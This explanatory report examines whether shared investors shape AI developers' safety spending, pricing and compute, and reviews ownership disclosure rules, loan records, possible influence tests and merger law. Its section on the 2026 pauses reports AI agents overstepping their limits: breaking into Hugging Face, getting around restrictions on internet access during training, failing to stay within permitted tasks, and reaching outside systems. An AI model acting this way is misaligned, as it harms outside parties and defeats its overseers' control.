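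*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) studies research that lowers a firm's costs and partly leaks to its competitors. Shared ownership reduces both research and output when little leaks, increases research when enough leaks, and increases output as well when still more leaks. The model does not cover safety, but safety work also varies in how much it helps competitors. A published test for dangerous abilities helps every developer, whereas a private fix to one model helps only its owner, so shared investors would have more reason to support the test.

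*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at a supply chain with one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates its fees. Each business can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents, such as wrong legal advice, cost the businesses money, and more training data makes accidents rarer.

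A joint owner seeking to maximise the industry's profit would generally want the businesses to invest less in safety, as with the reliability feature in the table above, because part of what each business gains comes from its competitors. If two businesses sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that they use about 15% more safety data than a joint owner would want. With five businesses, the figure is about 53%.

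The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, since its customers keep part of the gain from a safer model. An investor that owned both the provider and its customers would collect the whole gain and want more safety training. This could apply to Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic and also sell its models. However, Tsoy's economic model has no investors and only one provider, and it deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. It is therefore more useful for understanding embarrassing chatbot responses than rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

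What a developer gives up for safety also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking compute from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers reduces sales but doesn't change launch dates. Taking it from research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. A developer gives up less by taking compute from customers when reaching the frontier sooner would greatly improve the services customers later receive. If the improvement would fall below a threshold, it makes sense to take compute from capability research as well.

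In Gan's baseline simulation, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on the assumed effect of safety research, which nobody has measured. A shared investor may lose relatively little money when one developer turns customers away, because some of them will go to another developer it has invested in.

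### Investors who own the whole market

A "universal owner" holds so much of the economy that it bears much of the harm one company does to others. Condon (2020) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that a diversified fund could therefore gain by making oil companies cut emissions, even if the companies' shares fell.

Suppose a universal owner holds 2% of every listed company, and these companies are worth $100 trillion in total. A safety measure would cost AI developers $10 billion, of which the fund would bear $0.2 billion. The measure would also reduce by one percentage point the chance of an accident that destroys a tenth of the market's value. That reduction is worth 2% × $100 trillion × 10% × 1% = $2 billion to the fund. Suppose a second fund holds 2% of the AI developers, which are worth $5 trillion in total, and nothing else. It would bear the same cost for an expected gain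 of only $0.1 billion, so it would oppose the measure that the universal owner would support.

But the universal owner also gains from useful AI. If the same measure delayed improvements across the economy and reduced the market's value by 0.2%, the fund would lose $4 billion, twice what it gained from the lower risk. Many investors expect AI to raise profits in most industries, so owning the whole market could make them less willing to accept a pause in AI development.

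A portfolio's value also reflects only losses to the companies in it. It leaves out deaths, damage to public institutions and most harm to people who own no shares. Tallarita (2023) raises this objection to the climate argument in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*. He also points out that an asset manager runs many funds with different holdings, and can't sacrifice a technology fund's returns to help clients in a broader fund.

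In a reading of Anthropic's filing, thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, the company's stock and bonds will "perform identically". Investors have little financial reason to price in this extreme case, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it would happen.

Even a universal owner that wanted more safety might do little about it, because its manager would receive only a tiny part of the gain through fees and could earn the same amount if another fund did the work.

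### What developers are known to spend

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. The company called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

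Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the range as a share of the company's computing resources, but both percentages apply only to research compute. Serving customers took up to a third of Anthropic's compute spending. If research took the other two-thirds, safety's share of the total was about 4%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts compute and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, so safety research would have used roughly $360 million of compute in six months, or 2% of revenue. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because one week in July may not represent the preceding six months.

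Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no total for safety spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety.

Anthropic may stand to lose more revenue by enforcing its own rules than it spends on safety compute. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of the violations were presumably commercial and unrelated to safety, but stricter enforcement would still reduce sales. Anthropic says it keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates.

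OpenAI's best-known figure for safety spending comes from a July 2023 pledge. The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team that would work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. If OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and never provided the promised amount.

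The figures for safety staff at OpenAI are also old and incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. That count excludes people who handle security, misuse and routine testing.

Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published a comparable compute share. Google's and Meta's accounts also cover much larger businesses, so even their total research budgets would reveal little about their spending on AI safety.

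### Why the figures are not comparable

Accounting rules don't define safety spending. One developer might include the security guards at its data centres, while another might count only researchers who study misaligned models. A single project can also serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research needs more human expertise than computing power, so measuring safety work by compute can understate the effort. The percentage of compute used for safety also depends on which total is chosen, so the same work can be 6% of research compute and 4% of all compute. Neither percentage includes the revenue a company loses by delaying a model.

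Publications allow a rough comparison of companies' safety work. The analysis *safety blogs* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, which an AI model sorted by title. The accompanying discussion, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, reports that safety's share of Anthropic's output has fallen steadily. It suggests this may be only because staff who work on products have started to publish more. Titles also don't show how much money or compute went into each project.

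Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a better record, in which each company would log how many hours its chips spent on each task, along with the user, model and data involved, and publish totals by type of use. They estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check a large cut in capability research, but not to track a safety share that is itself about 6%.

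Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let several outside organisations monitor measures like its compute shares from inside the company. That would help show whether Anthropic's figures were right, but not whether its rivals spent more or less.

### The pauses of 2026

The 2026 pauses are better evidence of what developers will give up for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

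In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks during internal tests, Reuters reported. By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

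Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models reached real outside systems because a testing partner had left internet access on. Ordinary shareholders had good reason to support the training delay, since Anthropic could lose its lead if the model were stolen. The delay therefore doesn't show how much Anthropic would give up to protect outsiders.

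Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

In the same filing, Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its compute expenses averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, and its contracts commit it to much of its future compute spending whether or not it uses the chips. A long delay could also make it miss the revenue targets that Google can attach to its next $30 billion, so Google could discourage a pause without mentioning safety.

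Investors don't seem to have punished either company heavily. Anthropic disclosed its delay and the testing failures on 26 October, and its shares still rose 17% on their first day of trading less than four weeks later. OpenAI was reportedly still seeking money at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. But both companies were growing quickly, and the prices reflect everything else that investors knew. Neither company was listed at the time of its pauses, so we can't see the immediate reaction in a daily share price. The shares of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft don't help much because most of their value comes from other businesses.

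### Whether investors have pressed for more or less safety

Anthropic's change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026 is the episode that looks most like investor pressure. The earlier policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version replaced that commitment with non-binding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month.

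The timing alone is weak evidence, because a company that raises money this often will make many decisions close to a funding round. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, largely accepted that reasoning and noted that the new policy had not weakened any existing safeguards.

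Kaplan's explanation also doesn't fit well with the idea that shared investors steer developers. Under the model above, shared investors should object less to a pause than those who invest only in Anthropic. Investors that also sell compute are an exception, because a pause could reduce their sales. A joint pause would remove Kaplan's objection, but developers would first have to establish whether competition law allows them to agree on one.

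Anthropic's public filing, as thezvi reads it, plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety and rules out a slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. The filing is a prospectus meant to attract investors, which may explain its tone, but Anthropic had already taken this position in February.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also covers an exchange between Dario Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including a delay to its Mythos model, strict filtering of biological information and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included the abandoned pause commitment and heavy spending on automating AI research. Neither list mentions an investor's demand. Amodei's examples suggest that investors had not prevented Anthropic from making some expensive safety decisions.

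Shareholder proposals leave a clearer record because companies must publish the votes. Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. It did not ask them to spend more on safety. The proposals won about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft in December 2023 and somewhat less at the other two in 2024, where they had little chance because founders control most of the votes. Anthropic listed too recently to have held an annual meeting as a public company.

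Nvidia has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September 2026 that AI companies would set a safe pace of development on their own, Ghaffary reports. Nvidia would have reason to oppose limits that reduce chip sales even if it owned no shares in either company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view, so Huang's statement doesn't show an investor overruling a developer.

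The most visible pressure for caution came from employees. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The closest reported case of a shared investor pressing for caution is a complaint by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about one of Anthropic's models in June. There is no sign that Jassy asked Anthropic to spend more on safety.

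## What ownership and loan records disclose, and how to test for influence

The public learned of Amazon's complaint about one of Anthropic's models through a news report, because no disclosure rule requires investors to publish what they ask developers to do. The rules cover what investors own and, less completely, what companies have borrowed. These records can show that an investor has an incentive to influence a developer and some of the means to do it. To find out whether the investor has influenced the developer, a researcher also needs data on prices, compute and safety work, most of which developers keep private.

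### Ownership records

Outsiders learn much more about a developer once it goes public. While Anthropic was still private, they did not know the size of Amazon's and Google's stakes. Fortune, in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), expected the IPO to reveal it.

| Record | Who files, and above what threshold | When | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
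| Registration statement, then annual proxy statement | A company that sells shares to the public | Before the sale, then yearly | Directors' and executives' shares, owners of more than 5% of a voting class, and deals above $120,000 with any of them | Smaller owners, unless they are selling |
| Schedule 13D | An investor with more than 5% of a registered voting class that may seek to influence control | Within five business days; changes within two | Stake, source of the money, plans, related contracts | Non-voting shares, most private companies |
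| Schedule 13G | Passive investors, and holders from before the listing, with more than 5% | Between five business days and 45 days after the quarter, depending on the filer | Stake and voting power | Plans and contracts |
| Form 13F | Managers with at least $100 million of covered securities, mainly listed shares | Quarterly, 45 days later | Each covered holding | Private shares, bets against a company |
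| Form N-PORT | Mutual funds and most exchange-traded funds | Public at least quarterly, about 60 days later | Holdings, including private shares, and their estimated value | Venture funds, hedge funds, pension funds |
| Form D | A company or fund that raises money privately under certain exemptions | Within 15 days of the first sale | Amount raised, number of investors | Investors' names |
| Investors' own quarterly reports | Listed investors such as Amazon, if the stake is material | Quarterly | Value of the stake, gains and losses | Often the share count and special rights |
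| UK register of persons with significant control | UK companies, for anyone with more than 25% of shares or votes, or comparable control | Within weeks of a change | Who controls the company, and how | Smaller owners, shareholders of a listed parent |
| PitchBook | No filer; the company compiles it from many sources | Continuously | Funding rounds and investors by name | Often the size of each stake |

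*A Guide to Corporate Ownership Structures* gives the reporting threshold for Form 13F. For a private developer such as OpenAI, Form N-PORT is more useful because mutual funds must list and value their shares in private companies. The UK register adds little, since the British subsidiaries of American developers would name a parent company, not its investors.

The 5% disclosure threshold means a prospectus can omit large investors while listing directors with much smaller stakes. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to list anyone it knows to own more than 5% of a class of voting securities. Directors are listed however little they own. Anthropic's prospectus lists 176,050 shares for Vas Narasimhan, one of its directors, worth about $15 million at the offering price. Financial Express found that it also discloses the $9,999,614 that a company he owns with his wife paid for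 most of them. The prospectus doesn't name Altimeter, Dragoneer or Greenoaks, despite the $2 billion reported for each.

The ownership table also counts shares that a person does not yet have. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, appears with 9.5 million shares, but the footnotes show that he held only 153,960 of them directly. The rest were options that he could exercise within 60 days or that a trust held. Treating the larger number as his current votes would overstate them about sixtyfold.

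Company charters are another source, including for private companies. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* draws on the company's charter and its earlier versions, obtained from the State of Delaware. A charter sets out the number of shares in each class, which a researcher can match to funding rounds reported in the press, but it doesn't list who bought the shares.

### Why Amazon and Google escape the 5% rules

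Amazon owns more than 14% of Anthropic and apparently doesn't have to report it on Schedule 13D or 13G. The duty applies to holdings of more than 5% of a voting class, according to *Schedules 13D and 13G*, a guide for investors on a US government site. The text of the rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Filing of Schedules 13D and 13G*, excludes non-voting classes. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry votes only where the law requires it, which probably isn't enough to make them a voting class.

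A right to obtain voting shares could bring an investor back under the rules, because US federal regulations count people as owners of any shares they have the right to acquire within 60 days (eCFR). But Class N shares generally become voting shares only when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon doesn't obtain the votes itself. The notes it has converted so far also became Class N shares, Infobae reports.

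If the notes did convert into voting shares, Amazon's ownership cap might not excuse it from reporting. Under staff interpretations that the SEC (2017) last updated in November 2026, a cap removes the duty to report only if it is binding, for example because the holder can't waive it. Amazon "elected not to waive" its cap, which implies that it could have.

An ordinary fund reaches the reporting threshold when it holds 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares. About 7.6 billion of these shares were outstanding after the offering, so the threshold is roughly 380 million shares. That is only 2.9% of the whole company, worth about $31 billion at the offering price. ICONIQ's estimated 1–2% of the company would be below the threshold. A single buyer of about a fifth of Amazon's stake would have to file, because those shares would gain votes when sold.

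Investors who held more than 5% of Class A before the listing have until mid-February 2027, 45 days after the end of the quarter, to file a Schedule 13G. They can keep using this short form unless they buy more than 2% of the class within 12 months, in which case they must file a Schedule 13D or qualify for the short form on other grounds. For a newly listed company, purchases made while it was private can count toward the 2%.

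After the listing, Anthropic might not have to name Amazon and Google in its annual ownership table, because the rule in FindLaw covers only voting classes of stock. The public may then depend on the two companies' own accounts to follow their stakes. AllMind quotes one investor's quarterly report recording about $50.5 billion of upward adjustments to its non-voting Anthropic stock in the second quarter of 2026. A figure like this tracks the investor's financial interest but doesn't show what rights the investor has.

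Some investors have a financial interest in a company without owning any of its shares. In a total return swap, a bank pays an investor whatever the shares gain, and the investor pays the bank if they fall. The SEC staff confirmed in July 2026 that a standard swap settled in cash doesn't make the investor an owner for reporting purposes, unless it is part of a scheme to evade the rules. A fund could therefore gain from higher profits at two developers without appearing in either one's ownership records.

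### When pressure leaves a trace

A shareholder's choice between the two schedules can be a clue to influence. To use the short form as a passive investor, a shareholder must certify that it isn't trying to change or influence control of the company. The SEC staff said in February 2025 that a shareholder can usually discuss a policy with managers without losing the short form, even if it mentions how its view could affect its vote. A shareholder that makes its support for directors conditional on a policy change may lose the short form. The staff's examples include pay, social and political policies, so safety policy could presumably count too.

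A researcher could collect every switch from Schedule 13G to Schedule 13D at a listed developer and check whether prices or safety policies changed afterwards. Such switches may be very rare at Anthropic, because outside shareholders can't credibly threaten directors whom the founders or the trust elect. In September 2026, SEC staff added that a meeting requested by the company is less likely to count as pressure. Most contact between investors and developers will therefore not appear in these filings.

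Shareholders who act as a group must add up their stakes. In one of the staff's examples, investors who jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of a share offering are a group. On 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic listed, the staff said that negotiating the terms of a private placement together doesn't by itself make investors a group if each decides independently whether to invest and they make no other agreement about the shares. Shared investors could therefore bargain jointly with a listed developer over the terms of a share sale without filing a joint report.

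### Loan records

Loan records usually identify the borrower and often a lender. They are less reliable for identifying who bears the risk later, because banks sell loans to others.

| Record | Who files | When | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCC-1 financing statement | A lender that takes collateral from an American borrower | Usually when the loan starts; lapses after five years unless renewed | Borrower, lender or its agent, type of collateral | Usually the amount, interest rate and covenants |
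| Contract exhibits | A company that reports to the SEC, for its material contracts | With its registration statement and later reports | The contract itself | Redacted terms, contracts the company considers immaterial |
| Insurers' statements | American insurers, to state regulators | Full list yearly, trades quarterly | Each bond and its value | Often the developer behind a special-purpose borrower |
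| Credit funds' reports | Lending funds that report to the SEC | Quarterly | Each loan, its interest rate, due date and value | Loans by private funds that don't report |
| DealScan | No filer; a commercial database of large bank loans | Continuously | Original lenders, size, pricing, some covenants | Much private credit, later sales of the loan |

A search for Anthropic's name would miss some of its most important debt. The borrower in the $63 billion chip deal is a separate company that leases the chips to Anthropic, so a UCC-1 filing would appear under that company's name. The filing might list only the bank that acts as agent for the lenders. To identify a lender shared by developers, a researcher would have to find each leasing company, match it to the developer that uses the equipment, and then look for the leasing company's debt in insurers' and credit funds' lists of holdings.

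Even a complete list of loans wouldn't show when lenders gained power over a borrower. Chava and Roberts could study covenant breaches because public companies publish quarterly accounts, which they could compare with the limits in the companies' loans. OpenAI doesn't publish such accounts. A lender may also waive a breach in a private letter, which could set conditions on the borrower's prices or spending.

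Loan and ownership records sometimes overlap. A 13D filer must disclose where it got the money to buy its shares and, according to SEC staff, any material plans involving the company's debt. A lender that takes a developer's shares as collateral usually appears in the ownership records only if a default gives it the power to vote or sell more than 5% of a class of voting shares.

### What AI laws ask for

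From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership disclosure statement. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change.

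Anthropic went public six weeks before that date, which raised its threshold for naming owners from 5% to 50%. Amazon and Google each own far less than that. OpenAI would have to name its larger owners, such as SoftBank, for as long as it stays private. The state must publish a list of developers that have filed, but the section doesn't clearly require it to publish the owners' names. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

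The section doesn't require developers to disclose safety spending, and the law's other requirements cover what developers do about risk. Davis Polk reports that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could show that a developer had stopped running a certain test, but not how much it spent on the remaining ones. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

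California's SB 53 requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but it doesn't require a comparable list of owners. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and, for the most capable models, how they assess and reduce risks. It doesn't require them to publish their investors or a safety budget. Developers that sign an accompanying code of practice commit to giving their risk teams enough staff, money and compute, but the code doesn't specify amounts.

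### What the records miss

Some of the most useful documents are side letters, private agreements that give one investor extra rights. A side letter might give a venture fund monthly sales figures or the right to invest in the next round. Private companies don't have to publish side letters, and listed companies have to file them only if they are material.

Pooled vehicles hide the investors behind a stake. When Menlo gathered $750 million for Anthropic from many smaller investors, a Form D could show the vehicle's name and the amount raised but not who contributed. Ordinary venture funds also hide their investors, which may include a pension fund or sovereign fund that backs a rival developer through another fund. These investors usually have no say over individual companies, so not knowing who they are is more of a problem for measuring incentives than for finding influence.

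Redactions can hide the terms needed to test for influence. For example, outsiders can't tell whether a price rise or a delayed model would put Google's next $30 billion at risk, because Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets. Loan contracts can have the same problem if the company redacts the trigger for a higher interest rate.

### The data a test would need

A good test would start with a dated record of every investor's cash-flow rights and control rights in each developer. Cash-flow rights should include unconverted notes and swaps, since both rise in value when the shares do. Control rights should include votes, board seats, vetoes and contracts that an investor could end. The record should show when each investor agreed to buy, when it paid and when it received any rights, because these dates can be months apart.

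Loans need the same treatment, including their covenants, due dates and any later sale. A test for influence on prices requires data on what customers paid per completed task, after discounts, and what it cost to serve them.

Compute records should show when a developer ordered capacity, when the supplier promised it and when it arrived. The cost of replacing a supplier would help measure that supplier's leverage. Before the listing, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

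Safety resources are the hardest to record. The test would need the staff hours, chip hours and money each developer spends on safety, measured under one definition, and the number of days it delayed each model for safety reasons. It should also separate safety research that developers share from safety features that help one of them win customers, because investors with stakes in several developers would want more of the research and fewer of the features.

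### Profit weights under different assumptions about control

The earlier formula for λ uses control rights, which have no agreed measure at a company like Anthropic. A researcher should therefore calculate λ several times, using different measures of control. For example, λ could be the weight that Anthropic would put on OpenAI's profit because Amazon owns part of both.

Nvidia paid $30 billion for roughly 3.5% of OpenAI. If Amazon buys shares on similar terms with its $50 billion, it will own about 5.8% once it has paid in full. For Anthropic, the example uses stakes of 14.7% for Amazon, 13.7% for Google and 13% for the founders as one block, based on shareholdings listed by Financial Express. It treats all other owners as too small to affect the result.

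If control follows economic ownership, the formula's numerator is 0.147 × 0.058 = 0.0085. The denominator is 0.147² + 0.137² + 0.13² = 0.057, so λ = 0.15. The last column of the table below applies each λ to Anthropic in the earlier two-firm pricing example, with the rival's λ at zero.

| Assumption about control of Anthropic | Amazon's share of control | Anthropic's weight on OpenAI | Price effect in the example |
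|---|---|---|---|
| Follows economic ownership | 14.7% | 0.15 | +4.0% |
| Follows economic ownership, but managers average the weights that owners want | 14.7% | 0.06 | +1.6% |
| Amazon's contracts give it a tenth of control, and the founders have the rest | 10% | 0.04 | +1.2% |
| Follows votes | 0 | 0 | None |

Assumptions about control affect these results much more than the choice of share count does. Including all of Amazon's unconverted notes raises the first weight only from 0.15 to 0.16, whereas counting votes instead of shares reduces it to zero. The 10% in the third row is a guess, and a researcher could estimate it only by studying decisions on which Amazon and the founders disagreed.

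Each pair of developers also has two weights, one in each direction, and they can differ. OpenAI's weight on Anthropic would be zero if the OpenAI Foundation alone controlled OpenAI and held nothing in Anthropic, but Anthropic's weight on OpenAI could still be positive. A single number for the pair would hide that difference. Using the modified Herfindahl index would also introduce the problem with market shares that affected the airline studies.

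### A comparison around Amazon's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft and Nvidia, two strategic investors in OpenAI, agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025. In February 2026, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, announced an investment in OpenAI. The February deal is better for testing influence because Amazon had much more to lose at Anthropic than Microsoft or Nvidia did. The test would measure the effect of adding one more link between the developers, since others already existed.

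Comparing both developers' average prices before and after February would mostly capture falling costs. A better comparison uses differences between their products. Customers who leave Claude for another coding assistant may often choose OpenAI's, while customers who want cheap text processing may choose DeepSeek. If Amazon's stake softened competition, prices should rise relative to costs where OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals. The cheap products would be the control group. The test could be written as

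ln(p_st) = a_s + m_t + θ(D_s × After_t) + controls + error.

Here p_st is the price of a completed task with product s in month t. The constant a_s captures lasting differences between products, and m_t captures price changes common to all of them. D_s is the share of departing customers who would go to the other developer, measured before the deal. After_t equals 1 from March 2026 and 0 before. The controls would include serving costs and model quality. A positive θ means prices rose more, or fell less, where the two developers compete most closely.

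Suppose D is 0.6 for coding and 0.1 for text processing. Over the following months, coding prices fall by 30% and text-processing prices by 34%, with no difference in costs or quality. The difference in log price changes is ln(0.70) − ln(0.66) = 0.059. Dividing this by 0.5, the gap in D, gives θ = 0.12. Prices would then be about 12% higher for products with complete overlap than for products with none.

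Compute and safety need different comparisons:

| Outcome | Comparison | Prediction if Amazon's investment has an effect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and margins | Products where OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, against their other products | Prices and margins rise relative to the other products | No gap, or one that opened before the deal |
| Compute | OpenAI's waiting time at Amazon, against customers with similar orders in which Amazon has no stake | OpenAI waits less at the same price | Equal waits for equal orders |
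| Safety | Shared research against features that win customers, at OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta for comparison | Shared research grows relative to those features | Meta changes in the same way |

The compute comparison needs particular care because Amazon and OpenAI also expanded their supply contract by $100 billion that month, and a supplier may serve its largest customers first even if it owns no shares in them. SpaceX's dealings with Anthropic would help to separate the effect of ownership from that of being a large customer.

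Another option is a test like the one for breakfast cereal, using a cost that affects some developers more than others. The rent on Nvidia chips matters for Grok, which runs on them, and much less for Gemini, which runs mainly on Google's own chips. If a theory of pricing implied that Gemini's cost moved closely with Nvidia rents, the theory's predicted margins would probably be wrong. But Nvidia rents also rise when demand for AI rises, so the test would work only with rent changes caused by shifts in supply, such as a factory delay.

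### Why a statistical test would probably be inconclusive

With only five leading American developers, chance is hard to rule out. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had the two largest price increases of the five. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so this would happen one time in ten by chance. Researchers usually want a probability of one in twenty or less.

Using individual products increases the sample, but not by enough. Suppose there are ten products with high overlap and ten with low overlap, and that unexplained price changes typically differ by 20% between products. An effect would have to be about 25% for a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the 4% in the control table would take about 390 products in each group. Even that number assumes that each product's price moves independently, but one company sets the prices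 of many products at once.

Investors also choose companies that are already doing well. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in September 2025 and about $350 billion after the Microsoft and Nvidia deal. A developer growing that quickly could probably charge more no matter who invested in it, so higher margins after the deal might reflect the success that attracted the money. Comparing trends from before the deal helps, but a model released in the same month as the deal could also change margins.

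The timing of other events makes the safety comparison especially weak. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the same month that Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI. A simple before-and-after study would link the two even if Amazon had nothing to do with the policy. The quarterly risk reports that New York law will require can't provide a baseline, because the law doesn't take effect until 2027.

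Differences in definition could also obscure the effect on safety spending. In the earlier model, a profit weight of 0.15 raises shared safety research by 9%, which would raise a 6% share of research compute to 6.5%. Measuring the same work as a share of all compute would lower the figure from 6% to about 4%, a change four times as large.

Finding no effect would be hard to interpret. It could mean that Amazon had no influence, that competition from other companies made its influence useless, or that the data were too noisy to show an effect. Researchers could reduce the risk of a false positive by publishing their measures and dates before they look at the results. If they test 20 independent measures and there is no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

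A change in ownership unrelated to AI would provide better evidence. Anthropic's entry into a stock index would be one example, because the index's rules largely determine when funds must buy. But those funds would have little control over Anthropic, so the test would provide little evidence about Amazon's or Google's influence. A merger between two asset managers, like BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, would be more useful if the two managers had large voting stakes in different developers.

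### Documents that would settle more

Internal documents could provide evidence of influence that a regression can't. For prices, the most useful documents would be drafts of pricing decisions and the related messages. If an executive at one developer received a rival's unpublished price from a shared investor and then cancelled a price cut, the dated messages would show how the executive got the information and how it affected the decision. A record that the developer had planned the same price before the contact would be good evidence against influence.

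Suppliers' allocation logs should show who ordered what compute, who moved ahead in the queue and the reason given at the time. An internal calculation that added gains on the supplier's shares in a developer to the profit from selling it compute would show that the supplier considered its stake when deciding. That would be stronger evidence than a short wait for the developer.

The documents useful for testing influence on safety spending are budget requests, the replies to them, and the minutes of meetings that approved or delayed a model. If a safety team asked for more chips and managers refused after an investor objected, the investor's role would be clear, but shared ownership would be a poor explanation if they refused because customers needed the chips. Side letters and unredacted loan contracts would show whether an investor or lender could enforce its objection.

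Investors' own files could be just as revealing. If a fund had modelled how a price war between two of its companies would affect its returns, it at least understood its incentive, though the model wouldn't prove that anyone acted on it. Instructions to a director or a threat to withhold money would be much stronger evidence of influence.

The FTC could use an order like the one behind its cloud study to request price drafts, allocation logs and safety budgets from both sides of each investment. Outsiders could then compare the dates of these records, even if the agency had to hide some names. But finding no record of influence wouldn't rule out every form of it, because an investor that never asks a developer to compete harder leaves no record of that choice.

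## How merger law treats minority stakes

A merger review could uncover many of those documents, because competition authorities can demand internal files from both the investor and the developer. But an authority first has to show that it has the power to review the purchase. Lawmakers wrote merger rules mainly for purchases of whole companies, and each jurisdiction has its own test for when buying part of a company qualifies. British or German authorities can therefore sometimes review a stake that the European Commission cannot.

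### American law covers partial purchases

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids a company from buying "the whole or any part" of another's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. The law can apply even if the buyer doesn't gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over a 23% stake in General Motors that it had bought almost 40 years earlier. Du Pont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, and the court found that the shares had helped it win that business.

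A later case involved a shared investor, Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that held half-interests in two dairy businesses competing to supply schools in Kentucky and Tennessee. After the Justice Department sued, the cooperative gave up its votes in one of them. A federal appeals court still let the case go ahead in 2005, because owning part of both businesses could weaken competition even without control. The same reasoning would apply to non-voting shares in AI developers, although no outside investor holds close to a half-interest in two frontier developers.

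Section 7 exempts shares that an investor buys solely for investment and doesn't use, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. An index fund fits this description easily, but Amazon and Google fit it poorly because they also supply Anthropic and resell its models. The exemption is hardest to apply to an investor that softens competition by doing nothing, because it may profit from the result without having used its shares to bring it about.

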